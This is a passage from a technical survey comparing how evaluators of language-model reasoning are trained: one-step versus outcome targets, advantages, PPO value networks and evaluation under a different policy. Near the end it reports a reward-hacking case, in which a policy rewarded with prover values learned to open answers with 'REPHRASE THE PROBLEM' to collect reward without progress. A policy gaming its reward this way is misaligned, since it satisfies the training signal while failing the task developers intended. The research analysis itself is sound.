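In theory, one-step targets reduce noise but let systematic errors add up along the chain. Nobody can calculate in advance how large either effect will be for a neural network. Several teams have compared the two kinds of target, mostly to find out which works better rather than to measure how errors grow with length.

### Steering chat responses

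Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, made an early comparison for language models. They trained a small PaLM 2 model to predict, after every token of a chat response, the reward that the finished response would receive. One version, CD-FUDGE, used outcome regression. The other, CD-Q, used a one-step target averaged over all possible next tokens:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\bar f(s+a).$$

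CD-Q's target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with frozen scores in place of true values. An ordinary one-step target uses only the next token in the response, so it varies with that token. Averaging over possible next tokens removes this noise and leaves only the errors in the scores. The only other difference in training was that CD-FUDGE needed responses written by the base model, while CD-Q could learn from any responses.

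In the first experiment, the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, which a computer can measure exactly. The evaluator guided generation by choosing among candidate blocks of text. With six candidates per block, CD-Q roughly matched picking the longest of 50 complete responses, both in response length and in how close it stayed to the base model's usual behaviour. CD-FUDGE did much worse.

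To find out why, the team used both evaluators to predict the reward of finished responses, and CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. Both methods train on the actual reward for finished responses, so the extra noise probably came from training the same network on CD-FUDGE's noisier targets at earlier positions.

The second experiment used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two targets gave almost identical results. CD-FUDGE matched human preferences on 62.9% of test pairs and CD-Q on 63.1%, compared with 70.9% for the reward model whose scores they were trained to predict. Both also improved responses when used to guide generation block by block. CD-Q's advantage therefore depended on the reward. Mudgal and colleagues did not compare scores for partial responses with true values, and they studied response length only as a reward to maximise.

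### Judging half a response

Nikulkov's main reward models for chat responses combine both targets, but an appendix reports separate tests of each. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B and made one pass through the same pairs of responses, each labelled with the better response. The standard loss trains only the score of the complete response. Nikulkov added a term that pulls every earlier score towards either the final score, as in outcome regression, or the next token's score. The weight of this term varied between runs.

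The test cuts both responses of a new pair in half and checks whether the better one scores higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Target of the added term | Weight | Accuracy halfway (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.4 | 92.6 |
| Final score | 0.01 | 77.9 | 92.7 |
| Final score | 0.03 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| Final score | 0.1 | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| Next score | 0.1 | 61.1 | 92.4 |
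| Next score | 1 | 75.5 | 91.9 |
| Next score | 3 | 82.1 | 91.5 |
| Next score | 10 | 76.7 | 87.3 |

The best halfway accuracies are close, at 80.3% with the final-score term and 82.1% with the next-score term, but the next-score term needed 100 times the weight and lowered final accuracy slightly more. If a developer wants to keep final accuracy at about 92%, the final-score term gives higher halfway accuracy, 80.3% against 75.5%.

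Other measurements suggest that a weak next-score term achieves little because it smooths the scores but leaves intermediate scores far from the final ones. At weight 0.1, the mean squared difference between neighbouring scores had already fallen from 7.98 to 0.05, but the mean squared gap between intermediate and final scores had fallen only from 11.41 to 4.60.

With each term at its best weight, the gap to the final score was almost the same, at 1.73 for the final-score term and 1.80 for the next-score term. The difference between neighbouring scores was 0.50 with the final-score term and 0.01 with the next-score term. As in the earlier examples, small differences between neighbouring scores are little help in judging which evaluator is better.

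The labels on the final-score results may be swapped. Nikulkov also trained the final-score term without freezing the final score and writes that this damages final accuracy faster, but the tables as labelled show the opposite at every weight from 0.1 upwards. If the labels are swapped, the frozen version peaked at 82.0%, level with the next-score term.

The combination did better than either term alone. With a weight of 0.1 on the next score and 0.01 on the final score, accuracy was 84.7% halfway and 92.5% at the end. Nikulkov also trained a model with the mixed targets of Maystre and colleagues at λ = 0.95, and its halfway accuracy was 71.7%. That λ looks ahead only about 20 tokens in responses of up to 1,024, and the paper reports only one weight for the method.

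The combined model's intermediate scores were only approximately equal to the expected value of its final score. In that test, early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, but a perfect evaluator would show the same pattern, because whether a response will be preferred or rejected cannot be predicted with certainty early on.

A more useful check is the correlation between the current score and the change still to come. For a perfect evaluator, this correlation would be zero over all responses and would tend to be negative within the preferred and rejected groups taken separately. Nikulkov found a positive correlation. Prefixes with high scores tended to gain more by the end than prefixes with low scores, so the intermediate scores were too close together and did not fully reflect the information in the text so far.

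Nikulkov also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with both terms on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Its average F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, was 44.9. A step-labelled model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3, and one with 7 billion from the same family scored 73.5, so size explains little of the outcome-trained model's lower score.

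Step labels do not guarantee a good score either. Two step-labelled models built on the same Llama model as Nikulkov's scored 28.4 and 26.6. Another outcome-only method with the same base model and data, which is the closest comparison, scored 43.2. None of these results separates the effects of the two targets, and ProcessBench measures validity rather than value.

### Robots and software agents

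In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a robot's attempt at a task will succeed. The training data were 1,600 attempts with checked results at LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 890 of the attempts succeeded. The main method uses one-step targets computed with a frozen copy of the model that is updated slowly, and an appendix trains a separate evaluator on final results instead.

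The table compares the two versions on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. "Order" measures how consistently scores rise during expert demonstrations, and higher is better. "Error" is the mean squared difference between the last score of an attempt and the attempt's result. The step limits come from the paper's experiments on training robot policies.

| Task group | Step limit | Order, one-step | Order, final result | Error, one-step | Error, final result |
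|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 240 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Object | 240 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Goal | 320 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Long | 480 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

One-step targets did far better on order and slightly worse on error. The error column is weak evidence about bootstrapping because it covers only the last score, which both methods train directly on the result. An evaluator could have a small error on that score and large errors on all the others.

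The order column has a different problem, which is that it can favor an evaluator that measures progress over one that accurately estimates the chance of success. If a policy almost always completes a task, an accurate evaluator gives high scores from the beginning and has little room to raise them. In one successful attempt that Wu and colleagues show, the evaluator trained on final results gave high scores throughout. The high early scores are wrong only if the policy often fails from such positions, and the paper does not measure how often it does.

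One-step targets should still help more here than with text, because the evaluator receives only the five most recent observations it samples, so attempts that began differently can later look the same. One-step targets can then pool the results of those attempts, as in the example of web-page designs that share a checkout page. The comparison may also favour one-step targets because the team chose the number of observations and the update schedule by testing the one-step version on the Spatial tasks.

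The advantage in ordering was smallest on the Long group, which had the longest limit. The groups contain different tasks, so this is not clear evidence that error accumulates. The advantage also shrank mostly because the evaluator trained on final results did better on the Long group than on any other.

Two studies of language-model agents each found a weakness in one of the targets. *Digi-Q* (2025), which studies agents that operate devices, uses one-step targets to train only a small network on top of a vision-language model's representations. Training the whole vision-language model on these targets produced a much less accurate evaluator for the same amount of computation, and beyond some point further training reduced performance.

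In *ArCHer* (2024), outcome regression learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably. The data came from the three latest versions of the agent, so some of the outcomes came from older policies. The experiment therefore tests both how accurate the two targets are and how well they work when the policy is changing.

### Step labels and clipped targets

Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested temporal-difference training on process reward models for mathematics with their method, TDRM, but they didn't directly compare the two targets. Their conventional model learns a correct-or-incorrect label for every step. TDRM turns such labels into rewards and adds the evaluator's own later score. Neither model learns to predict the final result from partial solutions, and a separate outcome-only model learns only from complete ones.

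The team tested each evaluator by using it to choose among solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500. One 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote all the solutions, so every evaluator chose from the same candidates. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Base model of the evaluator | Candidates | Outcome-only | Step labels | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
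| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

TDRM led the step-label model by at most 2.2 points, or 11 problems, and with Llama and 128 candidates it trailed by 6 problems. If two equally good evaluators led to different results on 60 problems, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8. The paper's headline gain of 6.6% is a relative improvement over the outcome-only model. On GSM8K, with 128 candidates, TDRM scored 73.2% and the step-label model scored 71.3%.

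The lead also depended on how many steps ahead the target looked. With the DeepSeek model and 1,024 candidates, targets with n = 1, 2 and 3 gave 58.4%, 56.2% and 56.8%, and the two-step version only matched the step-label model. With 128 candidates, the two-step version did best, with 55.4% against 54.2% for the others.

In tree search, Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote the steps and the evaluator chose among 2 to 16 candidates at a time. TDRM outperformed the other evaluators, and its accuracy rose with the number of candidates. The reported gain of up to 23.7% is probably again measured against the outcome-only model, since that is the comparison in the paper's overview.

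The published formula makes it doubtful that bootstrapping caused these gains. A correct step gets a reward between 1 and 2, and an incorrect step gets one between −10 and 0, with the longest steps penalized least. For n = 1, the target is this reward plus the discounted next score, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

A correct step therefore has a target of 1, whatever the next score is. An incorrect step has a target of 0 unless it is longer than about 80% of the maximum length, because the penalty for shorter steps is greater than 1, which the next score cannot offset. Unless many incorrect steps are that long, the targets are almost the same as the conventional labels, so if the code follows the formula, nearly identical targets produced the scores of 58.4% and 56.2%.

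For n = 2 or 3, the target also depends on later labels. A correct step just before a short incorrect one usually has a target of 0, because the penalty of nearly 10 outweighs the reward. The evaluator therefore learns to predict whether the next one or two steps will also be correct, which is closer to value than a label for the current step alone. This could explain why TDRM gave much lower scores than the conventional model to the prefixes that the conventional model rated highest. Most of the paper's analysis uses the three-step version.

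Zhang, Cai and colleagues emphasise that TDRM's scores are smoother. The average mismatch between a score and its one-step target was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for the conventional model. But temporal-difference training directly reduces this mismatch, so a smaller mismatch isn't evidence that the scores are more accurate. TDRM's scores also changed less between neighbouring steps, relative to a measure based on the model's internal representations. True values aren't always smooth, though, and in the chain where one mistake is fatal, the value falls to zero in a single step.

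The reinforcement-learning results raise further doubt. The published gains come from mixing TDRM's score with the checked result, but an appendix includes runs that appear to use TDRM's score alone. These runs had higher average accuracy than runs using only the conventional model's score for three of the eight language models, equal accuracy for one and lower accuracy for four. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, average accuracy was 27.5% with TDRM's score and 45.6% with the conventional model's.

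TDRM is also a poor test of how errors accumulate. The labels supply outside information at every step, so the final result does not have to be passed back through a long chain of scores, and clipping often removes the next score's influence.

### Varying only the number of steps

None of these experiments varies only the horizon. The VC-PPO and VAPO experiments on long reasoning varied λ instead, and measured the language model's final accuracy. Nikulkov's results do show that one-step targets can remain useful over long chains, since the next-score term alone gave 82.1% accuracy halfway through responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

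Most of the tests would also fail to detect the kind of error the theory describes, because they compare scores with one another, and an error that all the candidates share does not change their ranking.

A direct test could divide the same set of solutions, each about 1,000 tokens long, into 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. This would change the number of bootstrapped links without changing the text, the results or the true values. For each division, a developer would train one evaluator on one-step targets and another on final results, using the same prefixes. The second evaluator would show how much of any change in error came from training on more prefixes.

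To measure value error, the developer would sample fresh completions from the policy that wrote the solutions, starting at the same relative positions in each solution. *TPPO* (2026) uses this procedure to track values through a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 completions per prefix, which would be enough here. The developer can then subtract the average sampling variance from the mean squared error.

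The error at the start would then help distinguish the cases in the theory. If every link added the same systematic error, going from 10 links to 100 would multiply the mean squared error by about 100. If the errors came from limited data, the factor would be about 10 when they all had the same sign and about 1 when they were uncorrelated. The systematic errors would have to be small enough to keep the scores away from 0 and 1, where the errors cannot grow further.

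Stopping training too early could distort the result. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) notes that one-step learning needs many updates to carry a reward back to earlier steps, which makes it vulnerable to accumulating errors on long tasks. The developer would therefore have to train until the scores for the earliest steps stopped changing. Otherwise, scores that were wrong because the reward had not yet reached them could be mistaken for accumulated error.

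To test longer reasoning itself, rather than the same text divided more finely, a developer could use chains of simple calculations and insert fatal mistakes at a chosen rate. The rate would have to fall as the chains grew so that half the solutions succeeded at every length. Accuracy per step would need to be 93.3% for 10 steps and 99.3% for 100. If it stayed at 90%, almost every 100-step solution would fail, and an evaluator that always returned 0 would again look accurate.

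## Detecting the change in value from one step to the next

A step's advantage is the change in value it brings. Advantages average zero over the policy's own next steps, so a positive advantage means the step is better than the policy's average next step from that prefix. Reinforcement learning needs advantages for *credit assignment*, working out which steps helped and which hurt when the only reward comes at the end. Step selection also depends on them. Candidates that continue the same prefix share the same $V(s)$, so the one with the highest value also has the highest advantage. An evaluator can reliably identify that candidate only if its errors are smaller than the differences in value between candidates.

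### More steps, smaller changes

The variances of the value changes along a solution add up to at most 1/4, so with $H$ steps the typical change is at most $1/(2\sqrt H)$. That is 0.16 for 10 steps, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000. Cutting the same text into more steps does not make the scores more accurate, though. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.14. If the changes and the errors both follow bell curves, the evaluator gets the direction of a change right with probability

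$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\text{typical change}}{\text{typical error of the difference}},$$

which is 77% for 10 steps, 61% for 100 and 54% for 1,000. The value error is the same in all three cases.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic here, because any error that neighbouring scores share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The true changes in value also vary in size from step to step. Li uses the term *critical fork* for a prefix where the choice of next step strongly affects the result. At most other prefixes, nearly any continuation works, so an evaluator could recognise the few decisive steps while only guessing at the direction of most changes.

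### The cost of measuring one step

The most direct way to find an advantage is to sample rollouts, and Li calculates the cost for the chain in which one mistake is fatal. Let $p$ be the chance of taking the right step and $P$ the chance that everything after it goes right. The value is $pP$ before the step and $P$ after a right step, so the right step has an advantage of $(1-p)P$. Each rollout from there succeeds with probability $P$, so the average of $n$ rollouts has variance $P(1-P)/n$. The noise shrinks to the size of the advantage at

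$$n=\frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2P}\approx\frac{1}{(1-p)^2P}\quad\text{for small }P.$$

| Steps remaining, 90% accuracy each | P | Rollouts to measure the advantage | Rollouts until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 187 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 19,300 | 194 |

The simpler approximation gives 287 and 19,400. All these figures are for a single step and assume that the developer already knows the exact value before that step.

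Every rollout after a wrong step fails, so the results for that step have no noise. Comparing two candidate steps with each other therefore takes far fewer rollouts than comparing one with the average. In this chain, a single success proves that a step was right, and the right candidate needs $1/P$ rollouts on average to produce one (last column). The extra factor of 100 comes from comparing the right step with an average that consists mostly of right steps. Where models can recover from mistakes, a success is weaker evidence that the step was right, so comparing two candidates directly saves fewer rollouts.

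The number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with chain length here because accuracy per step stays at 90%. If accuracy per step instead rises with length so that half of all solutions succeed, measuring the first step takes about 190 rollouts in a 10-step chain and 21,000 in a 100-step chain. This growth is only quadratic, but both numbers are still far above the eight rollouts per step in several of the training sets described earlier.

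Li also gives a bound that developers can use to avoid wasting rollouts. The variance of the advantages at a prefix is at most $1-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2$, which can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities alone. If the model gives one token a probability of 99.99%, the typical change in value at that point is at most 0.014. A large bound doesn't mean that the value changes much, because the model may only be undecided between two wordings of the same step.

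### Adding logarithms

Li proposes to avoid the exponential cost by learning values through bootstrapping and representing them as logarithms. On the error-free prefixes of the chain, each value is $p$ times the next, so

$$\log V(s_t)=\log p+\log V(s_{t+1}).$$

A right step then raises the log-value by $-\log 0.9=0.105$, however many steps remain. On the ordinary scale, the rise with 50 steps remaining is only 0.0005, which an evaluator with errors of 0.01 cannot detect. The method needs a small relative error. If every score is within 2% of the true value, the change in log-value is off by about 0.04 at most, and a rise of 0.105 is detectable at any distance from the end.

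Accumulated error also distorts changes in value less than the values themselves. If bootstrapping inflates scores by 1% at each of 50 steps, the first score ends up 64% too high, but the ratio between neighbouring scores is off by only 1%.

One difficulty is that the Bellman equation holds for values but not for their logarithms. In the earlier example, where a value of 0.48 leads to 0.6 or 0.2, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.43, and a possible next value of zero would make the average logarithm minus infinity. Training therefore has to average the values before taking the logarithm, which a cross-entropy loss does. A second difficulty is that bootstrapping cannot create evidence. In the 100-step chain, only about 5 solutions in 1,000 are still free of errors after 50 steps, so an evaluator would have to learn about late steps from easier problems or from correct prefixes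 that the developer supplies.

The paper contains no experiments. Its main prediction, that evaluators based on log-values should do best on long tasks, remains untested there.

### Value networks that stay flat

*TPPO* measures how well ordinary PPO value networks detect changes in value. At five checkpoints during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team took 512 responses and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine positions per response. From one position to the next, the network's score moved in the same direction as the success rate 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the success rate by 0.992, while the network's score rose by 0.036. The positions were a tenth of a response apart, so the network missed even coarse changes. Kazemnejad and colleagues had similarly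 found that a value network ranked next steps about as well as guessing.

A slow drift in the scores could push the accuracy above or below 50%, so an accuracy below 50% does not necessarily mean that the network learned something false about the steps. In the chain with 90% accuracy per step, nine out of ten steps from an error-free prefix raise the value slightly and the tenth reduces it to zero. A score that rose at every step would get the direction right for 90% of these steps, and one that fell at every step would get it right for 10%, although neither score contains any information about the steps.

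Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this *value flattening*. In their runs too, success rates jumped within a response while the network's scores barely moved. As training continued, the scores distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones more accurately but varied less within each response. This fits the suspicion that such networks' scores depend mainly on the problem and only a little on the steps.

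They trace part of the flattening to the training loss. When every position in a response of $T$ tokens has the same result $R$ as its target,

$$\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(f(s_t)-R\bigr)^2=\bigl(\bar f-R\bigr)^2+\frac1T\sum_t\bigl(f(s_t)-\bar f\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean score in the response. The last term penalises variation. With unlimited data this does no harm, because the true values still minimise the expected loss. But within a single response, variation only adds to the loss, so the network can learn that it is useful only by comparing different responses. Li and colleagues also find that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates, which pull their scores together.

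To fix this, they train the network at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, and add a fourth near the end of long responses. Squared error at the three positions fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three random positions, the smaller policy averaged only 36.6%, so using few positions is not enough on its own.

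The team also trained a value network on a slippery grid maze, where its scores can be compared with the true values. The network's scores were flatter and less accurate in larger mazes. But larger mazes also have more states to learn, and the training set-up stayed the same, so the test does not isolate the effect of longer paths.

### Building the score from changes

*TPPO* redesigns the network around the changes. Bayes' rule relates the odds of success before and after a step:

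$$\frac{V(s+a)}{1-V(s+a)}=\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a\mid s,R=1)}{\Pr(a\mid s,R=0)}.$$

The last factor is how many times more likely the step is in successful continuations than in failed ones. In the example with value 0.48, the better step begins 87.5% of the successful continuations and 53.8% of the failed ones, a ratio of 1.625. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds of success from 0.923 to 1.5, which corresponds to the value of 0.6. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of a prefix equal the log-odds of the problem alone plus one term for each step. For small values, log-odds and log-values are almost equal.

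An ordinary value network produces each score separately. The new network outputs a number at every token, adds up all the numbers so far and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. It is still trained to predict the final result at every position, so this is outcome regression without bootstrapping. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the learned numbers match the true ratios. The design mainly affects what is easy to learn, since an output of zero leaves the score unchanged and one large output shifts every later score.

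The design has a weakness at the start of the chain. The first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of only 0.005, so problems started with a score of about 0.49, apparently regardless of difficulty. Later outputs have to correct for this, so some of the changes in value may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than the steps. When a separate output set the starting score, scores varied more between problems, but training was less stable.

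To isolate the effect of the design, the team trained three networks on responses from a fixed policy. The table gives the percentage of changes in value whose direction each network got right. "Clearer changes" are those larger than one standard error of the rollout estimate.

| Value network | All non-zero changes | Clearer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
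| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

### Two points of sign accuracy, eight points on benchmarks

When PPO used the cumulative network, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A two-point improvement in detecting the direction of changes in value seems too small to explain gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points.

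The gap was larger in the runs that produced the benchmark scores, where the policy and the value network trained together. The cumulative network led by 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints of those runs. The measure also understates differences between networks, because it gives a change of one success in 128 rollouts the same weight as a fall of 0.99 in value. Sampling noise, which no evaluator can predict, mostly determines the direction of the smallest changes.

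A more important reason is that PPO did not use the changes directly. These runs set λ to 1, so the advantage estimate was $R-f(s_t)$. When the score is between 0 and 1, this estimate is positive for every token of a correct response and negative for every token of an incorrect one, so the score affects only its size. Subtracting any score that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected update unchanged, but an accurate score makes the update less noisy. The benefit therefore depends on how close the scores are to the true values, and on competition problems the cumulative network had smaller errors at every position tested.

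Another comparison supports this explanation. Switching the standard network from squared error to cross-entropy also improved the policy, although it barely changed sign accuracy in the fixed-policy test.

*TPPO* also reports that, over the last four checkpoints, the signs of its advantage estimates agreed with rollout-based ones 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. Most of this gain probably comes from the responses rather than the network. The rollout-based estimate is exactly zero wherever all the rollouts end the same way as the original response, and a zero almost never matches the sign of the network's estimate. These zeros were more common in the responses from PPO's policy. At the last checkpoint, the success rate did not change over 51% of PPO's intervals, compared with 32% of TPPO's. This 19-point difference is close to the reported gain of 19.4 points, and the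 two figures are within two points of each other at every checkpoint.

In one run, the advantage of each segment was the difference between the scores at its two ends, and the cumulative network also led to a better policy there. This is the best evidence that the changes themselves were useful. None of the experiments varied response length or bootstrapped the values, so they do not test Li's prediction about log-values.

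### Rewarding the change or the value

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy $\rho$, not just the one in training, are safe to use as step rewards. There is no such guarantee for rewarding each step with the value it leads to, which a developer might prefer because changes in value are hard to estimate.

Their counterexample for values has two steps. In the first, a policy chooses approach B or C, and in the second, it finishes the solution well or badly. Policy $\rho$ chooses B and would finish either approach badly. The table presents the paper's rewards as chances of success.

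| Solution | Chance of success | Sum of $\rho$'s values | Sum of $\rho$'s advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, finished well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, finished badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, finished well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, finished badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the values chooses C and succeeds two thirds of the time, even though B always succeeds when finished well. B has a value of 0 after the first step only because $\rho$ would fail to finish it correctly. Training on advantages corrects this misjudgement, since a good finish to B earns the full rise from 0 to 1. Training on values instead rewards C with 1/2 at the first step and then with most of that 1/2 again at the second.

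The guarantee also covers estimated advantages, but it weakens as the chain gets longer. If the typical error is $e$, the trained policy over $H$ steps can fall short of the best one by up to $2He$ times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the relevant prefixes. With 100 steps and an error of 0.01, the bound is at least 2, which is uninformative when the result is at most 1.

### Progress under another policy

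The theorem does not determine which policy's advantages help most. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against using the advantages of the policy being trained, because reinforcement learning on final results already strengthens steps in proportion to these advantages, and adding them again only rescales the update. They instead take advantages from a second policy, the *prover*, and combine them with the final result.

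A prover gives every step an advantage of zero if it never succeeds or if it can succeed from any step. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound is higher when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the policy generates, and lower when steps with a high advantage under the prover have a low advantage under the policy.

One of their provers makes $K$ attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any attempt does. Its value is $1-(1-V)^K$, where $V$ is the original policy's value. Hard labels overestimate $V$, but they are unbiased estimates of this prover's value. If two candidate steps lead to values of 0.02 and 0.05, setting $K=4$ widens the gap from 0.03 to 0.11. If they lead to 0.5 and 0.9, it narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.06. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, $K=4$ worked better than $K=2$ or $K=32$.

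Using a stronger model as the prover can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. In the chain with 50 steps remaining, a prover with 99% accuracy per step needs fewer than two rollouts on average to confirm a right step, instead of 194. In real solutions, however, a strong prover often recovers from a wrong step, which hides the difference between right and wrong steps. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter model worked better as the prover than the policy itself.

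During search, the team ranked candidates by the policy's value plus a multiple of the prover's advantage. Adding the advantage matters when candidates continue different prefixes, because a step that lowers a high value by 0.05 can still leave a higher value than a step that raises a low value by 0.20. The candidate with the higher value is the better choice if the policy will finish alone from there. But the search will keep selecting steps, so a prefix with good continuations may be better than its value indicates. The combined score was about eight times as compute-efficient as searching with values alone, although part of the gain may come from using two evaluators with different errors.

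In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages to the reward improved accuracy by more than 7 points over training on final results alone. Adding the prover's values instead made the policy begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and fail to find better solutions. Rephrasing makes no progress, so its advantage is close to zero, but the prover's chance of success stays high, so rephrasing earns a large reward under the value-based reward.

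This failure has a different cause from the one in Jia and colleagues' counterexample. In the update that Setlur and colleagues use, a step's process reward affects only that step, so values and advantages differ by an amount that all candidate steps from the same prefix share. Using either as the reward would give the same update if training included every candidate. But training samples only a few, and the shared amount reinforces whichever steps the policy happened to write.

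## Evaluating a model other than the one that produced the data

Developers rarely train a new evaluator for every language model. They download an existing one, or keep an old one after the language model has changed, so the data-collecting policy $\mu$ and the completing policy $\pi$ differ. The evaluator then has to score unfamiliar prefixes, because $\pi$ writes different steps or works on different problems. The correct score for a given prefix can also change, because $\pi$ may be better or worse than $\mu$ at finishing it.

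A judge of finished answers faces only the first problem, since a finished answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracks such a judge as reinforcement learning changes the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. An evaluator can therefore stay fairly accurate on new text. But if another model will finish the solution, the right score also depends on that model, even when the evaluator understands the prefix perfectly.

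Qiao and colleagues found that scores were too high when a weaker model finished the prefixes. They also tested an evaluator without changing the policy. Its errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger for geometry problems left out of training. They also found that the overestimate for the weaker model grows on unfamiliar problems, but this is harder to interpret. The weaker model had also written the prefixes in that test, so the result mixes the two effects.

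### The same prefix with a different value

In the chain where one mistake is fatal, a small difference in accuracy per step has a large effect on the starting value:

| Steps | Value at 90% accuracy per step | Value at 95% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 15 |

Outcome regression on solutions from the 90% model learns the values in the first column, no matter how many solutions it is trained on. If those values are used to evaluate the 95% model, the ten-step score is 0.25 too low, and if the two models are swapped, it is 0.25 too high. The absolute error is largest at 13 steps and then shrinks as both models' values approach zero, but the ratio between the values keeps growing by about 6% per step.

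One-step targets have the same problem if they use the next step recorded in the data, because they average over the steps $\mu$ generates. An evaluator whose only input is the prefix can't be right for both models. For the ten-step chain, the best single score is 0.47, which is off by 0.125 for each model.

### Reweighting whole solutions

A developer who has only solutions from $\mu$ can correct for the change of policy by weighting their results. If $a_k$ is the step written after prefix $s_k$, the weight for the rest of a solution is

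$$w=\prod_{k=t}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid s_k)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu(wR\mid s_t)=V^\pi(s_t).$$

The second equation holds because multiplying the probability of a continuation under $\mu$ by $w$ gives its probability under $\pi$. In the 50-step chain, each right step has a ratio of 0.95/0.9, so a correct solution has a weight of 14.9. Correct solutions make up 0.515% of the data, and multiplying that share by the weight gives the correct value of 0.077.

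The reweighted estimate is unbiased but noisy. A single weighted result has a variance of 1.14, compared with 0.071 for one sampled directly from the 95% model, so reweighting needs about 16 times as many solutions to reach the same precision.

Real models also differ in wording, which makes the weights far more extreme. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and every step has two possible wordings that do not affect correctness. Model $\mu$ uses each half the time, while $\pi$ uses the first 75% of the time, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. A 50-step solution has a weight of $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million, if it uses the first wording throughout, and about 0.0008 if it uses each wording 25 times.

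The average squared weight is $1.25^{50}$, about 70,000, so a weighted data set from $\mu$ is worth at most 1/70,000 as many solutions from $\pi$. The two models have the same values here, so an evaluator trained without weights would have been correct.

### Replacing one step at a time

One-step targets can avoid this product. For each recorded prefix, the developer has $\pi$ write a next step and uses the evaluator's score after that step as the target. On average, this equals the target that Mudgal and colleagues used for CD-Q. That target is why CD-Q could learn from responses that its base model had not written. At the last prefix, the developer checks the answer $\pi$ gives. If every fit is perfect, working backwards from there gives $V^\pi$ at every prefix.

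The product does not appear in the target, but it returns when one asks how accurate the scores are. The error at the start is still the expected sum of the Bellman residuals $b(s)$, now calculated with steps from $\pi$ and averaged over prefixes that $\pi$ writes. Training, however, makes the residuals small on prefixes that $\mu$ wrote. Let $C$ be the largest coverage ratio, meaning the largest factor by which any prefix is likelier under $\pi$ than under $\mu$. An average of squares over the prefixes of $\pi$ is then at most $C$ times the same average over those of $\mu$, so

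$$\bigl|f(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\bigr|\le H\sqrt{C\cdot\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_\mu\, b(s_k)^2}.$$

When $C=1$, this is the earlier bound for a single policy. The probability of a text prefix is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so $C$ is in the hundreds of millions in the example with two wordings.

The bound allows for the worst case, in which the evaluator's errors are concentrated on prefixes that $\mu$ almost never writes. An evaluator whose scores don't depend on wording cannot have such errors. For such an evaluator, the relevant ratio compares how often the two models write each *group* of prefixes with the same score, and in the example this ratio is 1. So how well the data cover the new model depends on which prefixes the evaluator scores the same, as well as on the two models.

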